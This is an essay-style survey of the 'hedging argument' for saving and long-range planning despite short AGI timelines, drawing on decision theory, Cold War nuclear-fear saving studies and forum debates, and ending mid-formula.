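# Planning for normal futures despite short AGI timelines: the hedging argument and its critics

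## The question, and how it was asked before 2023

The hedging argument is a reply to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and conclude that ordinary long-range planning is now pointless. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though writers differ on the exact threshold. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Defenders of the argument accept that either may be close. But they argue that a slower, more ordinary future is still possible and that many choices matter most if it happens, so individuals and governments should keep preparing for it.

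The usual example is a pension. Suppose Ana, who is 40, thinks AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and that it will leave the world either so rich that her savings are trivial or empty of people. She still pays part of every salary into a fund she cannot touch until she is 65. Whether this makes sense depends on how likely she thinks it is that AGI will not arrive before she retires, and on what the payments do for her in each case. Her friends ignore both when they accuse her of not believing her own forecast.

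### Spreads of probability and the value of an action

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People with short timelines expect it within a few years, and people with long timelines only after decades. The boundary between the two has moved over time, so it is safer to give a number of years than to say "short" or "long". In conversation people often give a single date, but a range of dates with probabilities makes more sense, and the latest dates in that range can matter more than the middle ones.

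Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben, also 40, have the same median forecast: a 50% chance of AGI within five years. Ben thinks that as long as AGI hasn't arrived, the chance of it arriving in the next year stays the same. The probability of still having no AGI therefore halves every five years, falling to 1 in 32, or about 3%, by the time he is 65. Ana thinks that if current methods haven't produced AGI in five years, something is probably blocking them, and the block could last. She puts 50% on the next five years, 30% on the twenty after that, and 20% on later or never. So despite their shared median, Ben's forecast gives him about a 3% chance of an ordinary retirement, while Ana's gives her 20%.

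That ordinary retirement belongs to a normal future, in which jobs, money, ageing and government continue in recognisable form for decades. In a transformed future, AI has made the world radically richer, radically different or empty of people. The arrival of AGI and the transformation of the world are separate events, though the example treats them as one. Someone who thinks pensions could remain in force after AGI arrives should put more weight on the normal future than Ana and Ben do.

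Most of the later debate rests on one rule from decision theory. The value of an action is the sum, over the possible futures, of the probability of each future times the difference the action makes in it:

$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i \, d_i(a)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of future $i$ and $d_i(a)$ is how much better or worse things go in that future because of action $a$. Writers on the subject often call the size of that difference leverage.

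The pension scheme offers two funds with identical contributions, so choosing the one with lower fees requires no sacrifice. That fund would leave a saver 4 units of well-being better off in a normal retirement and make no difference in a transformed future. It is therefore worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to Ana and 4/32, or about 0.13, to Ben. Both values are positive, so both should pick it. Ben's 97% probability of a transformed future adds nothing to the sum because it is multiplied by zero, so his choice depends only on the normal future, which he thinks very unlikely.

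Deciding whether to contribute at all is different, because the money comes out of this year's spending whatever happens later. Suppose a contribution reduces enjoyment now by 3 units and adds 20 in a normal retirement. Ana's expected gain is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 17 = +1, so she should contribute. Ben's is about −2.4, so he should not. Dividing the loss by the return gives the threshold, 3/20, so only people who put more than 15% on the normal future should contribute. This is hedging in the proper sense, giving up something in the future one thinks likelier in order to prepare for another, and it is not always worthwhile.

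The argument "it only matters if the world stays normal, therefore plan for normal" is valid when the plan costs nothing in the other future. Otherwise, it depends on the cost, including whatever else the money could have done, which may be a lot for someone who thinks they can influence how AI goes. Returns also shrink as savings grow. Ana's first few contributions keep her out of poverty at 80, while the last few buy a nicer car. Someone who comes to think a normal future is less likely should therefore usually reduce their contributions before stopping them altogether.

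### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People faced a version of this choice during the Cold War, with nuclear war in place of AGI. According to a story that circulates among people who worry about AI, the nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, declined to pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. Zvi Mowshowitz repeats the story in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) without giving a source.

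The nearest thing to first-hand testimony comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. He joined RAND in the late 1950s and worked on preventing nuclear war. According to Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn't Get to Leak*, a magazine profile, he writes in his book *The Doomsday Machine* that he doubted the effort would succeed and so did not bother with RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. He was recalling his own choice decades later, and his account is not evidence of what his colleagues did with their pay.

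Ellsberg, born in 1931, was giving interviews about that book in his eighties. His survival doesn't by itself show that staying out of the retirement plan was a mistake, since if he had been right about nuclear war, people might not have survived to point that out. But part of his pessimism rested on bad information. RAND's analysts expected a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, but in autumn 1961 a secret intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with forty American missiles. Ellsberg still feared a war by accident or false alarm. The plan's generosity also counts against his choice. If it meant large contributions from RAND, each dollar Ellsberg put in would have returned more, and even a fairly small chance of reaching old age would have justified joining.

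Did ordinary Americans do a milder version of the same thing? The economist Joel Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, began with a model that is the decision rule in another form. In its simplest version a household lives for two periods of about thirty years, and with probability $p$ a war at the end of the first kills everyone in it. The household does best when

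$$U'(C_1) = (1-p)\,\beta\,(1+r)\,U'(C_2)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are its spending in the two periods, $U'$ is the value of one more dollar of spending, $r$ is the interest rate and $\beta$ stands for ordinary impatience. A higher $p$ works exactly like more impatience: the household spends more now and saves less.

Using plausible numbers, Slemrod calculated that if the chance of war before the second period rose from near zero to 20%, saving would fall by about 6 percentage points of income among households quite willing to shift spending between periods, and by about 1.5 points among households very unwilling to. His formula also implies, though he did not take it this far, that the more flexible households would save nothing if the chance of war were two in three, and would rather borrow if it were higher.

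He used the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show, in minutes to midnight, how close they think the world is to catastrophe. He compared its setting with the US private saving rate for each year from 1948 to 1979, controlling for income, wealth and unemployment. A move from the calmest setting (twelve minutes) to the most alarming (two) was associated with a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate, which averaged 10.2%. He also tried a five-year average of the clock and two versions that multiplied the danger by the size of the Soviet arsenal. In all four cases saving was lower when the danger was greater, as he expected, and the relationship was statistically significant.

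The size of the effect is much less secure than its sign. For a move of the clock from nine minutes to four, roughly what happened between 1979 and 1981, Slemrod's estimates imply a drop in saving of about 0.8 points using the clock alone, but 3.9 points with the arsenal included. The clock moved only eight times in the 32 years, so the comparison rests on a handful of episodes, and anything else that differed between the tense 1950s and the calmer mid-1960s could explain the result. The editors' opinion is also only a proxy for what households feared. Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive. The working paper became a journal article, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986).

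Surveying individuals avoids some of these problems. Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, when fear of war was receding. The share of Americans who told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least an even chance had fallen from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993) found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving at all and planned to save less. The link held after controlling for demographic, economic and psychological traits. But the study compared different people at one point in time, and general pessimism that the controls missed could have caused both the fear of war and the lower saving. A later time-series study, *Did Americans'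 Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett and colleagues 1994), used public expectations alongside the Doomsday Clock and found a significant negative effect on saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

The small size of the response is arguably the more interesting result. Slemrod estimated from opinion polls of the 1950s and 1960s that between a quarter and a half of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within five years. Yet on his clock-only estimate, the worst of the Cold War reduced national saving by only about a sixth. People who told pollsters that war was coming may have been hedging against being wrong, or they may never have considered the belief when deciding how much to save. National saving figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and much the same uncertainty applies to anyone who announces a short AI timeline and keeps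 contributing to a pension.

### From nuclear war to AI

In March 2013 the American political blogger Kevin Drum asked the question about AI, and applied it to public policy as well as private saving. He expected AI by about 2040, and wondered why he still worried about Social Security, the US public pension system, and about global warming. Both are slow problems, whose costs build over decades, and on his forecast AI would arrive before the worst of either. Drum suggested that the worry might be a kind of insurance. Later writers added public debt and birth rates to the list of slow problems.

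Insurance is a good word for it. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, but whether they buy it depends on the premium. A government that raises taxes or cuts emissions for the sake of 2060 imposes the cost today, whichever future arrives. Its decision is therefore like Ana's decision about whether to pay in, rather than her choice between funds.

By 2022 the expected dates had moved closer, and people were describing what they had actually done. That year someone asked *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many readers take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. The questioner asked about personal decisions, such as savings, relationships and health, and assumed for the sake of argument that transformative AI was twenty years away. The respondents were self-selected and nobody checked their accounts, so the thread doesn't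 show how common their choices were.

Several were doing less to prepare for the distant future. One reduced contributions to a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, and moved the money into nearer-term investments because it would otherwise be out of reach for almost four decades. Another, expecting everyone to be dead soon, saw no point in retirement planning at all. A former early-retirement enthusiast had started spending. One person leaned towards skipping a mouth guard that would protect their teeth in later life.

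One commenter in the thread went beyond cutting back and suggested taking out a mortgage or another loan, in effect borrowing from the world after AGI, because a friendly superintelligence might somehow dissolve the debt. The commenter added that this was not financial advice. Slemrod's household also borrows once past its two-in-three threshold, but its risk was dying in debt, whereas a borrower in a normal future has to repay the loan.

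The fullest case for hedging came from a young doctor in India who thought it more likely than not that he would be dead by his forties. If AGI came quickly, he reasoned, it would either fix everything or kill everyone, and his savings would make no difference. He could prepare only for a slow rollout with years of mass unemployment, which he considered less likely. So he saved, planned to emigrate to a country rich enough to support its citizens without work, and ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years. He also meant to marry and have children. His reasoning closely follows the decision rule, and he noted that preparing required little sacrifice because he would be doing much the same job either way. His slow case isn't quite a normal future, though, because AI has taken the jobs and money matters more than it does now.

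Another respondent was content with a broad index fund, but thought even that would be useful only if people succeeded in making AI safe, governments handed out little or no basic income, shares kept paying returns, and money was worth having. A different commenter doubted that shares would keep paying returns, since upheaval on that scale might hit capital markets as hard as wages.

Others had changed very little. One father often wondered whether the careers his daughters hoped for, artist and teacher, would make sense in twenty years, but he mainly did nothing about it and encouraged them anyway. One programmer kept to his plan of working and retiring early, partly because giving up his nest egg would make him anxious, so saving benefits him now whatever the future brings.

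One commenter argued that if the forecast for AGI runs from 10 to 200 years with a peak at 20, a person probably shouldn't do anything unusual yet, beyond watching for strong signs that it is five to ten years away. When those signs appear, the person should switch from long-term saving to nearer-term enjoyment. This requires less sacrifice than betting early, provided the signs come in time and are recognisable. When asked what such a sign would look like, the commenter had no good indicators to offer, and observed that machines were still much worse than people at cooking, warehouse work and driving.

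## 2023 and 2024: keeping up a normal life, and the quarrel over pensions

By early 2023 OpenAI was releasing one striking system after another, and more people were frightened enough to want practical advice. That March Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, recommended keeping up a normal life, even though he thought AGI would very probably wipe out everything of value if people built it soon. He thought AGI might not come within his readers' lifetimes. Developers might run out of training data and of ways to improve their systems, or regulation and other barriers might keep AI out of most of the economy.

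His main claim is that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks the end is probably near. He gives about a dozen reasons. Some are not about hedging, since they would apply even if a normal future were impossible.

### Reasons for a normal life

The hedging argument for keeping up a normal life is that a normal future could still happen, and people will want to be ready for it. By 2025, some of his readers were asking for an update because the stall he had described now seemed much less plausible to them.

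He also argues that bringing pleasure forward gains little. Living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, he thinks, but then it starts to feel empty. A LessWrong commenter gives a numerical example. Someone has $5 million to spend over 50 years, and there is a 50% chance that the world ends after the first five. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of a steady $100,000. The improvement is tiny, equivalent to spending about 3% more throughout. Spending $550,000 a year for the first five years and $50,000 a year after that is much worse than the steady plan, equivalent to a 23% cut.

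This argument works only if there is enough time for the fun of a spree to fade and the bills to arrive. Mowshowitz thought there was, even under the most extreme forecasts he had seen, which put doom as likely within the decade. The argument is weaker against someone who expects doom in eighteen months, since Mowshowitz grants that a spree might stay enjoyable for up to a year.

Being unprepared also causes stress now, worries the people who love you, and puts off the people you work with. Preparing therefore brings some benefit whichever future arrives, which offsets part of the sacrifice that hedging requires. In the earlier example, Ben had only a 3% chance of an ordinary retirement, so giving up 3 units of enjoyment now to contribute to a pension was a bad deal. It becomes a good one if saving also gives him at least 2.4 units of peace of mind. An anxious person might get that much,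 but someone who is sure that AGI is coming and sleeps well without a pension would not.

The last reason is that people who have burnt their bridges find it hard to admit their forecast was wrong, because they would have to face what they have done to their own lives. Mowshowitz had watched people he knew act on an earlier confident belief about the future that he thought they had mostly picked up from one another, and he warned that the same thing might be happening with AI. He also thought it a very bad idea to burn bridges just to satisfy critics who ask why you haven't. Someone who says the world might end at some unknown date can go on doing most normal things without being inconsistent.

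### His answers on saving, debt and children

He says people should still save most, but not all, of what they otherwise would for retirement. He prefers to call this building up assets, because money could also be very useful in some of the stranger futures.

Mowshowitz advises against taking on debt, except for a mortgage. He argues that a loan due in 2033 gives you more to spend only if you don't intend to repay it, because otherwise you have to start preparing to repay it now. He applies this even to the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher who thought AGI could come very soon, would almost certainly come by 2050, and would then almost certainly kill everyone. On that view, Mowshowitz points out, there is still a good chance that the borrower will be alive when the debt falls due. He also allows an exception for someone who is highly confident that great change is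 imminent and has a good way to spend the money on changing the outcome.

He also says yes to having children, but not as a hedge. He thinks having children is good for both the children and their parents even if the world then ends, and he would rather exist for a while than never exist. He would consider different advice only for a very small number of people unusually well placed to help with the problem. One reader replied that they would love to have healthy children but wouldn't, because they expected the children to die early. A better forecast might settle that disagreement if it were optimistic enough. Otherwise, the two differ over whether it is good to give someone a short life.

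He concedes that, at the margin, people should do the most important things on their bucket lists early and give fun a somewhat higher priority. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a thread on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good, had made similar changes. The contributor was still saving for retirement but spending more freely and throwing more parties, and had moved into a career in AI.

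Mowshowitz's career advice is less convincing. He says he would, at the margin, learn to code, because if AI wipes out the demand for coding, that will be the least of your worries. This argument works only if coding is one of the last jobs to be automated. If it is automated earlier, programmers would lose their jobs while still having to pay their rent or mortgage.

### The pension quarrel

In February 2024 the argument about saving became more specific. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) described nearly six years of conversations about AI, though he warned that his memory was only so-so. The title comes from a London party in the summer of 2022, where a cheerful AI safety researcher told him that nobody at the researcher's workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. For weeks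 afterwards Tobes wondered whether to cut his own contributions.

This evidence of what AI researchers do with their money is one recollection of one remark about an organisation he doesn't name. People who cut back to the minimum pension contribution are also still saving. Where that minimum brings in an employer's contribution, the first money they save earns the best return, so they may be hedging quite sensibly.

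Tobes later asked the guests at an event he was running to mark their forecasts on a wall chart. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about twenty years, and the next largest was around a 75% chance in about seven. Saving for a pension is an easy decision for the larger group, unless they also expect AI to make everyone rich. For the smaller group, the decision depends on what they expect if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

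On the EA Forum, several readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions. One suggested that people working to prevent global catastrophes could treat their pension as a performance bonus. Another now regretted putting any money into their super, the Australian equivalent of a pension. Google had just announced Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI its video generator Sora. The commenter explained that the far end of their forecast range had moved closer, by more than the median had. The far end is the right part of the forecast to look at, but a week of product announcements is weak evidence about what the world will be like in thirty years.

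Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens and writes a blog, made a more practical argument in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024). He argues that Americans who avoid retirement accounts for the sake of flexibility often misjudge how much flexibility they are giving up. His main example is the Roth 401(k), a workplace account funded with after-tax income, in which growth is tax-free in retirement. Savers can move the money into an individual account, a Roth IRA, and withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty. They can also reach the gains early, for example through a schedule of regular payments or a hardship exemption. Some of these options are open only if the employer allows them or the saver has left the company. The law also protects about the first $1.5 million in a bankruptcy, and means tests generally ignore retirement accounts.

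One commenter called the choice of example catastrophically wrong. Early withdrawals of gains from a Roth account are taxed as ordinary income and usually carry a 10% penalty. Someone in the top federal bracket would lose 47% of the gains, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account, so each dollar of gains is worth 44% more outside the Roth if its owner needs it early. People who expect AGI soon may well own shares in AI companies, and if those shares rise twentyfold, nearly everything in the account is gains. The schedule of regular payments doesn't help much, because it spreads the money over the saver's whole life expectancy, and a person who expects the world to change in ten years could withdraw only a minority of it by then.

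The commenter preferred traditional accounts, where the saver pays income tax on withdrawals instead of contributions. Kaufman replied with an example at more ordinary tax rates, 24% on income and 15% on gains. Someone puts aside $100,000 of salary, it grows to 2.6 times that amount, and they take out $152,000 after tax before reaching retirement age. A traditional account leaves $46,000 over if the saver plans five years ahead, compared with about $16,000 for an ordinary investment account and $7,000 for the Roth. So the objection is correct, but it applies only to Roth accounts, and the loss is small for most people. It is large for high earners with big gains, a group that includes many who work in AI. The commenter still kept money in a Roth account as insurance against a collapse in AI progress.

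Most withdrawals from a traditional account before the age of 59½ incur a 10% penalty, according to Brookings' *Short term revenue effects of overall limits on exceptionally large retirement accounts*. Mowshowitz had claimed that the tax advantages do not take that many years to outgrow this penalty. At Kaufman's tax rates, that is too optimistic for someone still earning a full salary, because the investment must first grow about eightfold, which takes about thirty years at 7% a year. But if the saver withdraws after losing their job, and pays income tax at an average of 12% that year, the tax advantages outweigh the penalty from the start. An employer who adds 15% or more to each contribution also covers the penalty immediately.

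A different commenter asked whether people who wrongly stop saving suffer much. The RAND analysts of the Cold War story were clever people with office jobs, and nobody has reported any of them ending up destitute. They could have started saving again when no war came. Similarly, the commenter thought the next five or ten years would show whether AGI was close, so a decision to stop saving needn't be permanent.

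The numbers partly support this. If a 40-year-old stops contributing for five years and still wants the same savings at 65, the remaining contributions have to be about 40% larger, assuming returns of 4% a year. That is unpleasant but possible, and the pause does bring information. If five years pass without AGI, Ana's chance of an ordinary retirement rises from 20% to 40% by her own forecast. But RAND's analysts could count on finding work if they were wrong, and a programmer may not be able to if AI is good enough to lower their wages but not good enough to make everyone rich.

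### How much less to save

Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposed a rule of thumb on the EA Forum that falls between saving as usual and stopping altogether. Under this rule, people estimate the chance, X%, that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save X% of what they would otherwise have saved. He had started on a complicated model but decided that people were more likely to use something simple.

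A toy model shows when the rule works. This is Slemrod's household from the Cold War, without interest or impatience, and with $p$ now standing for the chance of a normal future. The saver earns an income of 1 in the first period, saves $s$ of it, and lives on the savings in the second. Money is useless in a transformed future, so the saver chooses $s$ to maximise

$$U(1-s) + p\,U(s)$$

When $p = 1$ the best choice is to save half. Suppose first that every doubling of spending adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility. The best choice is then $s = p/(1+p)$, and dividing by one half gives the share of normal saving that the person should keep:

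$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

More cautious people lose more from being poor and gain less from being rich. The usual measure of this caution is relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, which is 1 for log utility. Doubling someone's spending cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter at $\gamma = 2$, compared with a half under log utility. The formula stays the same except that $p^{1/\gamma}$ replaces $p$.

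| Chance of a normal retirement | Denkenberger's rule | Log utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% (Ana) | 20% | 33% | 62% |
| 3% (Ben) | 3% | 6% | 30% |

People who follow the rule save too little in every row, and far too little if they are cautious. As with Ana's contributions, the first dollars saved are worth the most, and cutting back in proportion to the probability gives up some of them. Denkenberger's own initial calculations had suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implies, though he thought most of his readers were young enough to adjust later. He also made exceptions for people whose employers match their contributions generously and for those who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon.

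But the table assumes that the saver has nothing else to live on. If the normal future includes a state pension worth a fifth of working income, the saver with log utility should keep exactly 50% of normal saving when $p$ is 50%, which matches the rule, but should save nothing when $p$ is 20%. The cautious saver should still keep 74% of normal saving when $p$ is 50% and 43% when it is 20%. So the rule is too low for cautious people with or without the pension, and can be too high for less cautious people with a decent public pension.

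Mowshowitz would use some of the money this frees to do parts of the bucket list sooner. Denkenberger points out that most of the list will become much cheaper if AI goes well, and he recommends donating the money instead, while donations can still make a difference. Enjoying things early makes most sense for people who expect a transformed future to be bad.

### If money still matters after AGI

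Another assumption of the model is that savings are useless once AGI arrives. The writer L Rudolf L argued nearly the opposite in December 2024. His reasoning was that it is surprisingly hard to buy results now, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to sell. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin started before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it. AI that can replace human labour removes this obstacle, because anyone who can pay for the computing power can run as many copies of the best worker as they like. Money then buys more than ever, and people who have only their labour to sell lose their bargaining power.

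He did not expect governments to reduce inequality. They have treated their citizens well partly because they needed educated and productive workers, and AI would remove that need. Large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from deliberate political choice. A basic income might prevent poverty, but people who owned capital when AI replaced labour would keep their advantage permanently.

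If he is right, savings matter more than the table suggests. Suppose Ana, who puts the chance of a normal retirement at 20%, also thinks there is a 30% chance of a transformed future in which her savings would be just as useful. Her $p$ in the formula rises from 20% to 50%, and with log utility the share she should keep doubles, from 33% to 67%.

One commenter accepted that money might well survive the arrival of AGI but still thought saving for AGI was a bad strategy. Savings might be lost if humans lost control of the AI, if there was a war, or if whoever controlled the AI redistributed wealth, perhaps to their favourites. Even if every dollar carried over, it would matter less to its owner. If a planet cost what a house costs now, someone with half a planet would live about as well as someone with a whole one. The commenter conceded that if money could buy a longer life, having twice as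 much money might be worth nearly twice as much.

The commenter also objected that, for people who want money in order to influence the future, influence is cheaper now. People trying to shape how companies build AGI are competing with billions of dollars in other spending, whereas afterwards they would be competing with something like a hundred trillion.

Someone else in the discussion estimated the value of giving now against saving to give later. A million dollars is about two billionths of the world's wealth, but since very little of that wealth goes to impartial causes, saving it might bring ten times that share of influence over them. If an extra $10 billion spent on AI safety lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1%, a million would lower it by one part in a million. On those figures, giving now is about a hundred times better. The commenter still wanted to save something, since different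 reasonable guesses could reverse the result. The 1% in particular is a guess, and the estimated benefit of giving now is proportional to it.

L Rudolf L replied that he wasn't really interested in whether individuals should save. He was worried about power, and his essay encouraged readers to do something ambitious while people still could. The part of his argument that still applies to an ordinary saver is the case for having some money if AI takes away wages before anyone sets up a basic income. Denkenberger expected savings to grow quickly and living costs to fall in such a period, so a modest sum might be enough.

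### Rich, or dead

In *Personal AI Planning* (November 2024), Kaufman explained why his private life took so little account of his own forecast. He expected serious changes within two to five years, but he was saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raising his children for what he called the world of the recent past. He looked at past returns and energy prices when he decided to buy more solar panels and not to buy a heat pump.

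He reasons that extremely capable AI will probably turn out either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it won't much matter how wisely he saved or invested. His private decisions matter most if AI brings only a modest change, perhaps on the scale of the internet, so he plans for that.

This applies the decision rule but counts the transformed futures as zero. That suits the dance bookings better than anything that costs money today. Kaufman himself thought the solar panels might have been a mistake even if the return was good, because they tied up money he could have kept available. He also said he might prefer renting a home if he didn't already own one.

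His other exceptions are also decisions in which the next few years matter a lot. If his children were older, he would think hard about how AI might change the careers that interested them. Couples might want to have children sooner or later than planned, depending on whether they cared most about being parents at all, seeing grandchildren, or genetic technology that might benefit children born a few years later. He was a little more willing to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints, rather than accept short-term discomfort for a long-term improvement, because medicine might soon get much better. He also suspected that markets were underestimating AI, but he hadn't acted on this because picking the winners was difficult.

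One commenter doubted that private choices stop mattering in a transformed future. The commenter argued that if people survive, a person's health and money at some crucial moment might decide whether they live for a million years, and even a small chance of that could outweigh everything else. The commenter admitted to not living by this reasoning, and wasn't sure that was rational. Kaufman's argument holds only if there is no such moment, or if nobody can prepare for it today.

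At work he did plan for the future he expected. AI makes it easier for an attacker to design and create a pathogen, so he thought it important to get a comprehensive detection system running quickly. He also expected AI to speed up the computational side of detection more than the building of partnerships, and to make historical data more valuable. He considered both when deciding what his team should do.

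## 2024 to 2026: the case for betting on short timelines

Kaufman planned his private life for a normal future and his job for a transformed one. Over the next two years, more people planned their whole careers around AGI arriving soon, and some also saw little point in saving money.

Many of them had 2027 in mind. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant roughly a model that could do the work of an AI researcher, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

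He reached this conclusion by extending trends. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, by his comparison, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Each year, developers used about three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms made that power about three times as effective. Together, these produced a roughly tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He added "unhobbling", which means turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks, and concluded that another jump of the same size was due by 2027. That would take the models from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert worker.

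*Summary of Situational Awareness*, an EA Forum post, points out that Aschenbrenner gave no probabilities. Someone who reads his "strikingly plausible" as 20% should plan very differently from someone who reads it as 60%. The trends could also slow if training data ran short or algorithms stopped improving so fast. But Aschenbrenner said that virtually nobody was taking what was coming into account. If that was true, very few people were preparing, and one more person could make a real difference.

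### From a forecast to a plan

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, gave advice based on a forecast like this. Its author expected AGI, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, by the end of 2027, and had run workshops on what to do about it. The post's main rule was to ignore anything that could wait until after AGI, because AGI could do it then. It also advised people who were planning to do one thing in preparation for another to try to skip to the second. For example, someone about to spend a year at an ordinary machine-learning firm to improve their CV should consider applying to a leading AI company straight away.

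The rest of the advice was more conventional and was for readers to stay out of debt and look after their health as they would with ten years to go. Debt could make it harder to get a security clearance, which researchers might need if the government took control of AI research.

In February 2026 the author moved the median for AGI to the end of 2029, which was nearly four years away. Fourteen months earlier, the median had been three years away. Someone who turned down a four-year doctorate because of the post could have finished it a year before the new date. The author still stood by the recommendations. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

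Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong (2025) in an interview for *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in *The Atlantic*, that he wasn't putting money into his 401(k) because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Wong that he expected full automation by the time he could draw on any retirement savings, if people were still alive.

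People don't have to be certain that they won't have a normal retirement to stop saving for one altogether. In the previous section's saving model with a public pension, the saver with log utility stops once the chance of a normal retirement falls to 20%, and the more cautious saver doesn't stop until it falls to 4%. Soares and Hendrycks also work to prevent a catastrophe, so they may think they have better uses for the money.

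### Where one person's effort counts most

So far the question has mostly been what a person gains from saving. Someone trying to help the world can use the same decision rule, but $d_i$ then measures how much their work helps everyone else, which may be largest if AGI comes soon.

Suppose Ana is thinking of leaving her job to reduce the risks from AI. She could start safety research now, which would do 6 units of good if AGI arrives within five years and 1 unit if it comes later. Or she could take a doctorate first, which would do no good in the early case and 4 units in the late one. Starting now is better if she thinks the chance of AGI within five years is more than one in three, so she could be right to start now even if she thinks AGI will probably take longer. The hedging argument applies the same reasoning to saving, but there it favors planning for a normal future, because that is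 where savings matter. Ana gives extra weight to short timelines because that is where her help matters most.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, wrote in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (April 2023) that he would act as if he had four years before AGI was close enough to change what he should be doing, and three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He didn't explain why he chose four years, which was less than his median estimate, but the choice is fairly safe for someone in his position, since he would have more time than he had planned for if AGI came later.

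He didn't plan to work at full speed, though. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and thought this had probably made him less productive. He compared the coming year to the first year of a four-year degree, in which each month is about 2% of the whole degree. He also set aside about a fifth of his effort for learning things with no immediate use.

An animal advocate replied that campaigns for cage-free eggs and new laws can take 15 to 20 years to pay off, so perhaps advocates should do as much good as they can in the next seven years. Another reader suggested that if AGI might spread factory farming to other planets, advocates should instead try to influence what happens after those seven years. So even people who agree that AGI is close can disagree about whether to aim for quick results.

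The philosopher Toby Ord defends slower projects in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He had stopped considering another book because there no longer seemed to be time. But a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts only about a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI arriving before then, so the project keeps about 80% of its value. By the same reasoning, someone who in 2025 put a 25% chance on AGI by 2040 should have lowered their estimate of a fifteen-year plan's value by only about 25%.

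That calculation slightly favors long plans, because it includes only the chance that AGI arrives before the first results. If the benefits of the fifteen-year plan are spread over the thirty years after 2040 and would end when AGI arrives, and the yearly chance of AGI stays constant, the right discount is about 43%. Ord also grants that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they have taken AI into account.

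Ord wants hedging in both directions. Governments and academics mostly plan for a normal future, so he wants them to prepare more for AI arriving early. People who already work on AI risk may be planning too much for short timelines and neglecting projects that need more than five years.

One reader of the essay still thought most people should focus on short timelines. They put about 25% on fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also argued that work aimed at early AGI is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. In Ana's case, if immediate research did 2 units of good under late AGI instead of 1, the threshold for starting now would fall from a third to a quarter. The reader's argument seems right for much technical research, but wrong for a new field or organisation, which may take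 a decade to build whenever somebody starts. The reader was most drawn to the objection that much of the work should aim to improve the world after AGI rather than prevent a catastrophe, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. They didn't agree with either point, but were very uncertain.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) examines this in more detail. It treats the value of the future as $P \times V$, where $P$ is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and $V$ is how well things go if people do avoid one. Someone can try to raise either number, and the gain is

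$$\Delta P \times V \quad \text{or} \quad P \times \Delta V$$

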